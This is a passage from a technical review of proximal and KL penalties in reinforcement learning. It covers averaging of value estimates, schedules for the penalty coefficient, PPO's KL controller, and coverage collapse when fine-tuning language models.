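| Freeway (MinAtar) | 55 | 59 | 62 |
| Seaquest (MinAtar) | 16 | 49 | 115 |
| Space Invaders (MinAtar) | 96 | 140 | 229 |
| MountainCar | −105 | −99 | −199 |

The two DQN columns differ only in the added term, which improved the score on every task in the table. The StaQ column is harder to interpret because StaQ also differs from DQN in its exploration, use of two value networks and handling of stored data.

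Averaging can't help in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A policy that picks actions uniformly never reached the goal in five million steps. StaQ starts from that policy, so it received no reward and converged to the maximum-entropy policy. When Davey and colleagues repeated each chosen action for about ten steps, StaQ learned a good policy with the same penalty settings.

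### Replayed data as an average

A replay buffer can also do the averaging itself. Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, looked for a cheaper version of Politex, which needs the sum of all past value functions. Their program measures the rewards that followed each action, stores these measured returns, and trains a single network on the returns from all policies so far. With squared error and a flexible enough network, the best fit for action a in state s is

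$$\hat q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i n_i(s,a)\,\hat q_i(s,a)}{\sum_i n_i(s,a)}$$

where q̂_i is the average return measured under policy i, and n_i is how many such returns the buffer holds. If every policy took the action equally often, this is exactly the plain average that the proximal penalty produces.

The policies usually did not take an action equally often. If one policy took an action 900 times with an average return of 0.5, and a later one took it 100 times with an average return of 0.9, the plain average is 0.7, but the network learns 0.54. So when the policy mostly stops taking an action, the action's learned value stays close to what it was when the policy took it often. Lazić and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

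DQN has correlated errors, but its replay buffer does not average them, even though it also mixes old and new data. The buffer stores transitions, and DQN recomputes their targets from its latest reference network, so no old value estimates remain in the buffer.

Lazić and colleagues bound the total reward lost during T steps compared with always following the best policy. Earlier analysis gave a bound proportional to T^{3/4}. They reduce it to √T by analyzing the error in the running average of the estimates instead of the error in each estimate. For a million steps, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 to 1,000. The √T bound assumes that the error of the average shrinks like 1/√k after k policies, as it would if the errors were independent. They prove this for linear value functions under assumptions that guarantee enough exploration, but not for neural networks.

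The experiments did use neural networks, though small ones with a single hidden layer. Each method was run 20 times on Cart-pole and on Ball-in-cup, where the program must swing a ball into a cup, and results were reported for its best step size out of six. The replay version learned about as much per policy update as Politex and several methods with an actor. It also ran quickly, scoring best of all methods after 30 minutes on Cart-pole and second best after 200 minutes on Ball-in-cup.

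Averaging the networks' weights instead was less reliable. It did best on Ball-in-cup but failed to get close to the optimum on Cart-pole. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so a network with the average of their weights may compute something unrelated. Lazić and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each new network from the previous average.

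### An error that never changes

All these methods compute an average, or something close to it, so none of them can remove an error that is the same at every update.

Take a language model choosing between two answers, A and B, that start out equally likely, with the proximal penalty alone. Let the reward model's score for answer y at update j be r(y) + b(y) + n_j(y), where r is the true reward, b is a fixed error and n_j is independent noise. After t updates,

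$$\ln\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)}=\frac{t}{\lambda}\big[r(A)-r(B)\big]+\frac{t}{\lambda}\big[b(A)-b(B)\big]+\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big[n_j(A)-n_j(B)\big]$$

The true difference and the fixed error both accumulate in the policy in proportion to t, while the typical size of the noise grows only like √t. Changing λ doesn't change the ratio of the fixed error to the true difference, because λ divides both by the same number.

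Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 0.2, but the reward model overrates A by 0.3 because A is longer. A then appears better by 0.1. If the noise in each measured difference has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the policy favours A is 54% after one update, 84% after 100 and 98% after 400. More averaging makes the policy more likely to prefer the worse answer. These percentages are the same for every value of the KL coefficient λ. A larger λ only weakens the preference after a given number of updates. Without noise, the policy's probability of choosing A after 50 updates is 99% with λ = 1 and 62% with λ = 10.

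A fixed error is harmless if it is the same for both answers, because b(A) − b(B) is then zero. Davey and colleagues similarly prove that, in problems with many steps, an evaluation error that shifts all values by the same amount does not affect whether the next policy is an improvement. A reward model does no damage this way if it scores every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount, but it does if it scores only long answers too high.

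Fixed errors do more damage when there are more answers to choose from. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and the reward model's fixed errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The top-scoring answer is then overrated by about 1 on average, and the policy will concentrate on it however many updates it averages over. If the errors were instead independent at each update, averaging over 100 updates would reduce the top answer's overrating to about 0.1.

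A fixed-reference penalty doesn't remove the error either, because the policy settles at probabilities proportional to μ exp((r+b)/τ). In the example with two answers, if the reference model assigns both the same probability, A's probability settles at 73% for τ = 0.1 and 52% for τ = 1. The stronger penalty limits the harm from the error, but it also weakens the response to correct scores.

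## Changing the coefficient during training

With a constant coefficient, an estimate with a huge error counts as much in the policy as an accurate one. If λ varies, a program can give less weight to the estimates that seem least reliable, or start with a strong penalty and weaken it during training. Either choice changes how many estimates the average effectively contains.

### The bound for a varying coefficient

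Write λ_k for the coefficient at update k and η_k = 1/λ_k for the step size. Starting from the uniform policy and unrolling the updates as before gives

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k}\eta_j q_j\Big)=\exp(S_k h_k),\qquad S_k=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\eta_j,\qquad h_k=\frac{1}{S_k}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\eta_j q_j$$

S_k is the sharpness, which was t/λ when λ was constant. Raising λ tenfold for one update makes the policy move a tenth as far at that update and gives the estimate from that update a tenth of its usual weight for the rest of the run.

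Theorem 2 of Kitamura and colleagues bounds the loss for any sequence of positive coefficients, again with the penalty in the evaluation step and a single pass per evaluation:

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_{k+1}}\|\le\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)S_k}\bigg(\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\varepsilon_j\Big\|+\Big(\eta_{k+1}+\eta_0+\sum_{j=0}^{k}|\eta_{j+1}-\eta_j|\Big)q_{\max}+\gamma\ln|A|\bigg)$$

The errors now enter the bound as a weighted average, with the same weights as the estimates. If η is constant, the differences vanish and the bound is essentially the earlier one.

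The sum of differences comes from changing the coefficient. In the proof for constant λ, consecutive terms cancel. When η changes between two updates, they cancel only partly and leave a remainder of up to |η_{j+1} − η_j| q_max. The whole bracket in front of q_max equals 2η_{k+1} if λ only falls, and 2η_0 if λ only rises.

Raising the coefficient and then lowering it increases the bound more. Suppose γ = 0.9, q_max = 10, and λ is constant except for one update at which it becomes enormous. The step size then drops to almost zero and returns, which adds 2η to the sum. In a run of 1,000 updates, this raises the bound by 0.4. A spike at every hundredth update adds about 4 to the bound, however long the run is.

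Kitamura and colleagues use this term to argue against sudden increases in η, but the sum is the same whether η recovers in one jump or in fifty small steps, because it measures the total distance η travels. A slow recovery makes the bound slightly worse, since S_k grows more slowly in the meantime. The case for gradual changes rests more on their other argument, that neural networks tend to train better when settings change slowly.

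### Setting λ from the size of the error

Giving inaccurate estimates less weight may make the weighted average more accurate. Suppose 99 of 100 independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 100. The standard deviation of their average is about 1.0 with equal weights, but 0.10 with weights inversely proportional to the standard deviations.

Kitamura and colleagues turn this into a rule:

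$$\lambda_k=\max\big(\alpha_1\|\varepsilon_k\|,\;\alpha_2\lambda_{k-1}\big)$$

The first option raises the coefficient as soon as a large error arrives. The second lowers it by a constant factor α_2, slightly below 1, once the errors are small again. The resulting algorithm is called Geometric Value Iteration because each update takes a weighted geometric mean of the old policy and a new one.

The constant α_1 limits how much any single error can change the policy. When λ_k is at least α_1‖ε_k‖, the error ε_k changes each action's log-probability, before rescaling, by at most 1/α_1. With α_1 = 2, this limit is 0.5, whether ‖ε_k‖ is 1 or 100.

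However, the rule uses the size of the actual error, not its typical size, and this can prevent errors from cancelling. Suppose an entry's error is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so that it averages to zero. If each weight is exactly 1/|ε|, every error contributes either +1 or −1 to the weighted sum. The negative errors are nine times as common, so the weighted average settles at about −0.88, whereas equal weights would bring it to zero. The rule is therefore safest when errors are symmetric, or when the large ones would not have cancelled anyway.

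The maze experiment by Kitamura and colleagues is of the second kind. It uses the mazes described earlier, with a large positive error at every hundredth update. Each maze is a five-by-five grid, a move goes in a random direction a tenth of the time, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. With α_1 = 2 and α_2 = 0.9, an error of 50 sets λ to 100. It then falls below 1 after 44 updates and is about 0.003 just before the next error.

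| Method | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|
| Geometric Value Iteration | lowest gap after about 50 steps, then below 0.001 |
| Constant λ = 50 | a similar gap after about 1,000 steps |
| Constant λ = 30 | faster than λ = 50, but the gap oscillates and exceeds 0.01 |

Geometric Value Iteration reached its lowest gap before the first large error, at step 100. So its speed came from the falling coefficient, and the error-driven part helped only afterwards, when the gap stayed small. Kitamura and colleagues also tuned α_1 and α_2 for the best result and gave the rule the exact size of each error. With a small α_1 the method never reached the best policy, and with a small α_2 it oscillated heavily. These results show that a rule given the exact error sizes can beat a constant coefficient in this problem, but a real program doesn't have access to them.

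### Temporal-difference error as a substitute

The size of the errors, ‖ε_k‖, is unknown during training, so Kitamura and colleagues replace it with the largest temporal-difference (TD) error in a batch of 32 transitions. The TD error is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. They also smooth λ with moving averages so that one batch cannot change it abruptly.

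TD errors can be large even when the estimates are accurate. If the last action of a task earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, its exact value is 0.5, but the TD error is always ±0.5. With α_1 = 2, such transitions keep λ near or above 1 as long as they appear in the batches. The TD error is also large when a program first receives a reward, although the new information is correct. Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably learn more slowly where exploration matters, since rare samples have less effect.

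The experiments with the deep-learning version used LunarLander, CartPole and a version of Pendulum with five discrete actions. The baseline was DQN with the Munchausen term, a constant coefficient and otherwise identical settings. The experiments omitted the target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that normally supplies the next state's value to keep training stable. Each method ran with five seeds and was tested for ten episodes every 300 steps.

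On Pendulum and CartPole, the error-driven version learned more stably and its largest TD errors were much smaller. Its coefficient stayed below 10 on both tasks. One of the constant-coefficient runs used 10, so a stronger penalty cannot explain the improvement over that run. Kitamura and colleagues conclude that changing the coefficient mattered more than its size. They report no such advantage on LunarLander. They show learning curves but no table of scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

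The stability may have another explanation. To avoid very large numbers, the network learns values divided by the current coefficient. When λ rises from λ_k to λ_{k+1}, the training target multiplies the next state's value by γλ_k/λ_{k+1}. In a table this only changes the units, but in a network it also makes the targets smaller, and probably the gradient steps too. Some of the benefit could then come from slower learning after a large error rather than from the better-weighted average.

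### Why growing steps are fast when the values are exact

When errors stay small, the rule reduces to λ_k = α_2 λ_{k−1}, a preset schedule with geometrically growing step sizes. Several papers analyse such schedules for exact policy mirror descent, which evaluates each policy fully and without error before changing it, and leaves the penalty out of the evaluation.

The simplest case is a choice between two answers with exact rewards. If A is better than B by g and both start at 50%, the loss at sharpness S is

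$$\frac{g}{1+e^{gS}}\;\le\;\frac{0.28}{S}$$

whatever the value of g. With constant λ, S grows in proportion to the number of updates, so this limit falls like 1/k. If λ starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth at every update, S reaches about 339,000 after 100 updates, compared with 100 for a constant λ of 1.

Problems with many steps need a longer argument. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, derives an inequality that links one update to the next. Let δ_k be the loss of policy π_k, averaged over the states that the best policy visits in the long run, and let D_k be the average KL divergence of the best policy from π_k. Then

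$$\delta_{k+1}+\lambda_k D_{k+1}\;\le\;\gamma\,\delta_k+\lambda_k D_k$$

The loss on the right has a factor of γ, but the divergence does not. With a constant λ, adding up these inequalities gives a bound that shrinks like 1/k. If instead λ_k = γλ_{k−1}, the right side equals

$$\gamma\big(\delta_k+\lambda_{k-1}D_k\big)$$

and the whole quantity δ_k + λ_{k−1}D_k shrinks by at least the factor γ at each update. This is called linear convergence. The divergence itself doesn't have to shrink, because its coefficient does.

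With γ = 0.9, four actions, an initial loss of 10 and an initial λ of 1, these bounds guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 after about 10,400 updates with a constant λ and after 67 with a shrinking λ. Policy iteration, which has no penalty and always takes the action with the highest exact value, needs 66. When the values are exact, the penalty has no errors to average out, so the best schedule removes it quickly.

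*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) proves linear convergence for this schedule, η_{k+1} = η_k/γ, and for any schedule that increases η faster. The rate can be slower than γ if performance is measured from starting states that rarely lead to the states the best policy visits. For example, if a state's share of the best policy's visits is ten times its share of the starting distribution, the guaranteed factor with γ = 0.9 is 0.99 per update instead of 0.9.

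Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, remove this dependence. They prove that the loss from any state after k updates is at most 2γ^k/(1−γ), provided that the step size adapts to the current policy. They also prove that no version of policy mirror descent can improve on the factor γ in the early updates, and that, in general, a step-size schedule must adapt to the policy to achieve this factor.

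Lan reaches a similar rate with two penalties. If the second penalty is permanent and the aim is to maximise the regularised objective, a constant λ is enough for linear convergence at rate γ, as long as 1 + τ/λ ≥ 1/γ, or equivalently, the averaging weight β is at most γ. This agrees with the earlier bound for two penalties, where the initial phase became much longer once β exceeded γ.

For plain reward, Lan keeps β equal to γ and shrinks both coefficients together. Unlike a reference reset, this keeps the initial policy as the reference for the second penalty, but the penalty's strength tends to zero. In one version, both coefficients and the bound on the loss halve every 14 updates when γ is 0.9, or every 138 when γ is 0.99.

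### How many estimates still count

Under noise, a shrinking coefficient favours recent estimates. If λ shrinks by a factor c per update, an estimate that is i updates old has c^i times the weight of the newest. For independent errors of equal size, the effective number of estimates is the number that a plain average would need for the same noise:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i c^i\big)^2}{\sum_i c^{2i}}=\frac{1/(1-c)^2}{1/(1-c^2)}=\frac{1+c}{1-c}$$

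The effective number is 19 for c = 0.9 and 199 for c = 0.99, however long the run continues. It is three for a schedule that halves λ at every update.

These are exactly the weights of a moving average with β = c, so a shrinking proximal coefficient discounts old estimates as quickly as a second penalty does. But a second penalty holds the sharpness at 1/τ, whereas here the sharpness keeps growing, so the policy becomes more and more deterministic even though the average it is based on gets no more accurate.

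The table uses the earlier example in which A is better than B by 0.1 and each estimate of the difference has noise with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that every update brings a new estimate for both actions.

| Schedule for λ | Effective estimates after 300 updates | Chance that the policy favours B after 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 300 | 4% | under 0.01% |
| proportional to 1/k | 225 | 7% | under 0.01% |
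| shrinks by c = 0.99 | 180 | 9% | 8% |
| shrinks by c = 0.9 | 19 | 33% | 33% |

A coefficient that falls like 1/k is a reasonable compromise. The effective number of updates being averaged is three quarters of the total, so the noise keeps falling, while the sharpness grows with the square of the number of updates.

In problems with many steps, the same forgetting appears in the evaluation. Let T̃ be an evaluation pass that includes the shrinking entropy bonus. After the first few updates, the telescoping argument gives

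$$h_{k+1}-\tilde T h_k=c\,\big(h_k-\tilde T h_{k-1}\big)+(1-c)\,\varepsilon_{k+1}$$

So the left side is a moving average of the errors with β = c. The scheme behaves like ordinary value iteration with smoothed errors, as it does with a second penalty. If there are no errors, the left side tends to zero and h_k converges.

The theorem of Kitamura and colleagues does not show this convergence. For a geometric schedule, its cost of change tends to

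$$\frac{4(1-c)}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\,q_{\max}$$

which is 44 for c = γ = 0.9 and q_max = 10, more than any policy could lose. With c = 0.99 it is 4. Since the recursion above converges without errors, this remainder comes from the proof and not from the algorithm. The theorem is more useful for occasional changes than for steady geometric ones.

Xiao analyses a schedule with c = γ, so its memory is as long as the horizon. But with noisy estimates, Kozuno and colleagues needed a longer memory to give a guarantee for the last policy alone. A schedule meant to produce a good final policy should therefore probably shrink λ more slowly than it could with exact values.

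### Larger batches in place of a longer memory

A growing batch can make up for the forgetting. If the step size and the number of scores per update grow by the same factor, every score has equal weight again, because a batch with twice as many scores also gets twice the weight. But a batch that grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per update is about 38,000 times its original size after 100 updates.

Lan's stochastic version divides training into epochs, which last 14 updates when γ is 0.9, and doubles the step size η at the start of each. In the analysis, noise with variance σ² adds a loss proportional to ησ². For this loss to halve in each epoch while η doubles, the variance has to fall to a quarter of its previous value, so the number of simulated runs per state and action has to quadruple. The runs also have to get longer, because cutting them off early ignores later rewards and causes a bias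 that averaging over more runs does not remove.

Dividing the bound on the loss by about 1,000 takes ten epochs, or 140 updates. By then the batch is about a million times its initial size, and each epoch accounts for roughly three quarters of all the data used so far. A program can hardly follow this schedule for long, but it shows that large batches can replace averaging over updates, because each estimate is already an average of many samples.

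Xiao instead fixes a large batch from the beginning. With an error of at most e in every value estimate, the bound for growing steps never falls below

$$\frac{4e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

even with the most favourable starting states. For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05 this is 20, twice the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 1 requires an error of 0.0025. The bound depends on the largest error and allows no cancellation, so it probably exaggerates the loss from random noise. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) extends growing steps to policies represented by models such as neural networks, and its bound also levels off at a multiple of the error per update.

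The sample counts in these analyses are far higher than those for the best tabular methods. Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to the eighth power of the horizon is enough, while the known lower bound is proportional to the third power. At γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10, so these powers are 100 million and 1,000. Johnson and colleagues focused mainly on exact values and used a simple method to estimate noisy ones, so the difference doesn't prove that growing steps waste samples.

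### One constant step for the whole run

Other analyses keep the batch small and choose a single λ from the planned number of updates. In one of Lan's results, each update uses one simulated run per state and action, and the best constant coefficient for k updates is

$$\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2(1-\gamma)\ln|A|}}$$

where σ is the typical size of the error in the value estimates. With σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and four actions, λ should be 19 for a run of 100 updates and 190 for a run of 10,000.

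Lazić and colleagues use the same square-root scaling in their analysis of Politex. If the program changes its policy K times and the estimated values in any state differ by at most Q_max, they set

$$\lambda=Q_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{K}{8\ln|A|}}$$

With Q_max = 1 and four actions, this gives λ = 3 for 100 policy changes and λ = 30 for 10,000. The values from the two formulas can't be compared directly, because one formula uses the size of the errors and the other uses the range of the estimates.

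Both formulas favour a stronger penalty for a longer run, whereas the bound of Vieillard and colleagues is always lowest for the smallest λ. The results differ because the analyses measure different things. Vieillard and colleagues bound the loss of the last policy. Lazić and colleagues count the reward lost at every step of training, and Lan's result concerns a policy drawn at random from the run. Under both of these measures, an early overreaction to noise counts even if later estimates correct it. A small λ makes such overreactions larger and a large one delays improvement, and the square root balances these two effects.

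A constant λ chosen in this way still lets the policy become sharp, because its final sharpness, k/λ, grows with the square root of k. Quadrupling k doubles both λ and the final sharpness.

Lan's two methods need about the same total number of samples, apart from logarithmic factors, and halving the tolerated gap takes about four times as many samples with either. The method with a constant step and small batches also needs four times as many policy updates, while the one with growing steps and batches needs only one more epoch, and its guarantee covers the last policy. The growing schedule is therefore attractive when changing the policy takes a lot of time or resources, or when large batches can be collected in parallel. If the batch size has to stay fixed, a rapidly weakening penalty is less accurate than a constant one.

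### Controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target

The penalty version of PPO adjusts its coefficient, λ, to keep the KL divergence between the old and new policies near a target. It raises λ if the divergence is above the target and lowers λ if it is below. The adjustment depends on how far the policy moves, whether the movement comes from correct differences in value or from errors.

For small updates, the multiplication rule gives

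$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_k}(q_k)}{2\lambda^2}$$

where the variance is that of the estimated values across actions, weighted by the old policy. Holding the divergence at a target d therefore means setting λ to the standard deviation of these values divided by √(2d).

Suppose two actions are equally likely and one appears better by 1. With a KL target of 0.01, the controller sets λ to about 3.5, whether that difference is exact or pure noise. An error-driven rule would reduce λ when the difference is exact, since there is no error to guard against. Kitamura and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that limit the KL divergence at each update, because the limit may slow learning even when the estimates are exact.

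The two approaches agree when noise causes most of the differences between estimated values and the policy stays about equally spread out. The standard deviation of the values is then roughly proportional to the size of the noise, so both approaches raise λ when the noise grows. Noise can cause most of the differences when all the likely actions are almost equally good.

The controller and an error-driven rule also differ when the policy becomes more certain. If the two actions have probabilities of 99% and 1%, and a noisy estimate favours the rare one by 1, a λ of about 1 is enough to keep the KL divergence at 0.01. The error is as large as before, but the controller allows a step more than three times as large in log-odds. The two methods also differ when an error shifts all the values in a state equally. This doesn't change the policy, so the controller doesn't respond to the error, while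 an error-driven rule raises λ unnecessarily.

For language models with pass-or-fail rewards, one suggestion is to scale λ with the pass rate, the share of a prompt's sampled answers that succeed. A trainer can measure this rate without computing TD errors.

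## Penalty strength and number of updates in language models

A language model can usually give a good answer some of the time before reinforcement learning starts. Huang and colleagues study how strong the proximal penalty should be to make the most of that ability. They count the gradient steps needed inside each policy update as well as the number of updates, which most earlier theory does not do.

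Coverage, C, measures the base model's starting ability. It is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the base model's probability of giving a best answer to a prompt. This is the average number of answers a trainer would have to sample to see a best one. If the model has a 1% chance of giving a best answer to each prompt, C is 100.

Their method, approximate policy mirror descent, works in rounds. At the start of each round, the trainer makes the current policy the reference. It then takes several gradient steps on expected reward minus the KL penalty. Each round approximates one update of the multiplication rule, with the complete answer as the action. The formulas below use the step size η = 1/λ.

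### How many rounds

If every round is solved exactly, the policy after t rounds is the base model times exp(tηr), rescaled. Write J for a policy's expected reward and J* for the best achievable. Then

$$J^*-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{\ln C}{\eta t}$$

The proof follows the probability p_t of a best answer to one prompt. Each round multiplies it by exp(ηr*)/Z, where r* is the best reward and Z is the old policy's average of exp(ηr). The highest value of the penalised objective is (ln Z)/η, which cannot exceed the new policy's expected reward, because the penalty is never negative. Therefore

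$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}\;\ge\;\eta\,\big(r^*-J(\pi_{t+1})\big)$$

A round that ends with a gap above Δ thus multiplies the probability of a best answer by more than exp(ηΔ). That probability starts at 1/C and cannot exceed 1, so there are fewer than ln C/(ηΔ) such rounds. The expected reward never falls between rounds, so once the gap is at most Δ, it stays there. Averaging over prompts gives the general bound.

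With approximate rounds, Huang and colleagues replace C by 2C. The number of rounds that guarantees a gap of at most Δ is

$$T=\frac{\ln(2C)}{\eta\,\Delta}$$

rounded up. For C = 100, Δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 106 rounds at η = 1 and 1,060 at η = 0.1. The base model matters only through a logarithm: with C = 10,000, the first number rises from 106 to 199.

The actual number of rounds depends on how good the other answers are. If the wrong 99% of answers all earn 0, exact updates at η = 1 reduce the gap to 0.05 in eight rounds. If they all earn 0.93, it takes 53 rounds, because the updates shift probability slowly between answers with similar rewards.

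### How accurate each round must be

The guarantee for approximate rounds requires each new policy to be very close to the exact one. The KL divergence between them may be at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\ln(eT)}$$

In the example, this tolerance is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ at η = 1 and 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ at η = 0.1. It is small because errors can add up on a rare answer. A KL error of size e can change an answer's probability of 1/C by a fraction of roughly √(Ce). If T errors are all in the same direction, the total is T√(Ce), so e must shrink in proportion to 1/(CT²) to keep the total small.

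This assumption is pessimistic. The sum of independent errors would grow roughly as √T instead of T, so a much looser tolerance would probably be enough. The analysis doesn't account for errors cancelling between rounds, which was the main benefit of the proximal penalty in the earlier error bounds.

Meeting the tolerance also ensures that, for most prompts, every policy during training gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did. With 106 rounds, this holds for at least 79% of prompts.

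### Gradient steps inside a round

To count gradient steps, Huang and colleagues assume a softmax linear policy. Each pair of prompt and answer has a fixed list of features φ(x, y), and training adjusts one weight vector θ:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top\theta_*$$

This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The reward must be linear in the same features, so an exact round adds ηθ_* to the weights. The constant B is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of θ_*. No reward can exceed B, but B can be much larger than the highest reward. For example, suppose every answer has its own feature. If one answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, B is 1. If a hundred answers earn 1, B is 10, though the highest reward is still 1.

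A weak penalty makes a round hard because the target is far from the current policy. Huang and colleagues show that the remaining gap on the penalised objective is at most half the slope towards the target, multiplied by the largest ratio of the target's probability for an answer to the current policy's. If the current policy gives an answer a thousandth of its target probability, the slope can be almost zero while the gap is still large. These ratios can grow exponentially in η.

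Let D be the largest distance between the features of two answers to the same prompt, times the length of θ_*. D is at most 2B. With exact gradients and a suitable learning rate, the bound on the number of steps K in a round is

$$K=\frac{\eta^2D^2\,e^{\eta D}(1+\eta D)}{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{in}}}$$

A tenfold stronger penalty requires about a hundred times more accuracy, which might seem to require far more steps. But the factor η² in the numerator cancels this, because a stronger penalty also puts the target closer to where the round starts. When λ is large, the number of steps per round hardly depends on it. Apart from a logarithm, total gradient steps are therefore proportional to

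$$\frac{e^{\eta D}(1+\eta D)}{\eta}$$

The table applies these bounds to the earlier example, with C = 100 and Δ = 0.05. Each answer has its own feature, and one answer has a reward of 1 while the rest have a reward of 0. Here B = 1 and D = √2.

| λ | η | Rounds | Steps per round, relative to λ = 1 | Total steps, relative to λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,597 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,060 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
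| 1 | 1 | 106 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 22 | 740 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.4 million | 140,000 |

Too strong a penalty raises the total in proportion to λ, but too weak a penalty raises it exponentially. If we ignore the logarithm, the total is lowest at η = 0.62/D, or about 0.44 in this example.

Huang and colleagues choose η = 1/B, which is close to this. This choice keeps the ratios between the policies within fixed limits throughout a round: no answer becomes more than about 150 times as likely as under the reference, and the target never gives an answer more than about 55 times its current probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of gradient steps is proportional to CB³/Δ³, so halving the gap Δ takes eight times as many steps.

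The bound's constants are far too large for planning a training run. In the example with sampled gradients, they lead to about 7 × 10¹⁴ gradient steps in each of the 106 rounds. The bound is useful for showing how the required computation changes with λ, though it may exaggerate how quickly computation grows as the penalty weakens.

In the analysis of the version with clipping, the total number of sampled answers grows like λ² when λ is large, because the batch for each round and the number of rounds both grow roughly in proportion to λ. This growth also follows from requiring every round to be accurate by itself. In the earlier examples with independent noise, many small updates from single estimates did about as well as a few larger updates from large batches, so the λ² growth may be a weakness of the proof.

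### Coverage collapse with a fixed reference

With a fixed-reference penalty of strength τ, the final policy is the base model times exp(r/τ), so τ has to be small for that policy to come near the highest reward. But a small τ also allows the policy to move far from the base model during training.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this goes badly. One answer earns 1, a second earns 1 − 3Δ, and a large group of others earns 0. The base model gives the best answer a probability of 1/6 and the second 1/3, so its coverage is 6, which is favourable. To get within Δ of the best reward, the policy must make the best answer at least twice as likely as the second. The best answer starts half as likely, so its odds against the second must rise by at least a factor of four. Because the two rewards differ by only 3Δ, τ can be at most 3Δ/ln 4, or about 2.2Δ.

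Gradient ascent then begins by favoring the second answer over the best one. The gradient on an answer's score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With Δ = 0.01, the average starts at 0.49, so the gradient is 0.085 for the best answer and 0.16 for the second, which has a lower reward but is more common. Expected reward keeps rising because both answers take probability from the useless ones. When those are nearly gone, the average is about 0.97 and the best answer is rare. Its gradient is now a tiny probability times 0.03, and training stalls. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

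The multiplication rule has no such phase, because the factor exp(ηr) doesn't depend on how common an answer is. Every exact round improves the odds of the best answer over the second-best.

They prove that for any fixed-reference penalty and any learning rate α up to 1/5, a run that reaches the gap Δ and stays within it needs at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\Delta)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\Delta}$$

gradient steps, even with exact gradients. With α = 1/5, this is about 680 steps for Δ = 0.001 and 57 billion for Δ = 0.0001. In the first case the best answer's probability falls from 17% to below 0.3% before it recovers. For Δ = 0.01, however, the formula gives less than one step, and the theorem doesn't cover gaps above 1/64. It proves that exponential slowness is possible when the target is very close to the optimum. It doesn't show that a run aiming for a gap of 0.05 will suffer from it.

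Their only experiment uses a similar problem, altered to make the stall easier to see. The best answer has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/16, the second has a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 1/3, and a hundred others have a reward of 0. All gradients are exact, and the learning rate is 1.

| Method | Coefficient | Gradient steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
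| Fixed reference | τ = 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | λ = 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | λ = 1.28 | 520 |

τ is about as large as it can be while still letting the final policy reach the target. With a coefficient of 1.28 instead, the reward under the fixed reference would have settled at 0.47.

The closed-form rule reaches 0.99 in 30 rounds at λ = 1.28. The run with 100 steps per round also reaches 0.99 in its 30th round, so it solves each round almost exactly. The run with ten steps per round needs 52 rounds but far fewer gradient steps in total. The 100-step run may still be faster if every round needs a fresh batch of answers and generating them takes most of the time.

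Even shorter rounds are not necessarily better. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the reference, so the penalty does not affect the first step of each round. If the reference is reset after every step, the penalty has no effect at any λ, and training is plain gradient ascent on the reward.

The comparison is limited, partly because it did not involve a language model. Huang and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 and kept the largest, so each method might converge faster at a higher rate. They also tried five reset intervals, while the fixed-reference run had no such setting to tune.

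### Matching the clipping range to the penalty

The same theory gives a rule for setting PPO's clipping range. If every reward is between −R and R, an exact round multiplies the probability of any answer by a factor between exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR). The answer's own reward and the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1 can each change the probability by up to a factor of exp(ηR). Huang and colleagues set the clipping range to this interval.

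If the clipping range is narrower than the one that matches the penalty, clipping could remove the incentive to go all the way to the intended policy, and the round would then have a different target. A wider range doesn't change the target, but a few answers whose probability has risen enormously can then dominate the estimate, so the batch has to be larger. For R = 1, the matching range is 0.14 to 7.4 at λ = 1 and 0.82 to 1.22 at λ = 10. The second range is close to the 0.8 to 1.2 that trainers often use with PPO. A stronger penalty should come with tighter clipping, and changing one without the other can make the change less effective.

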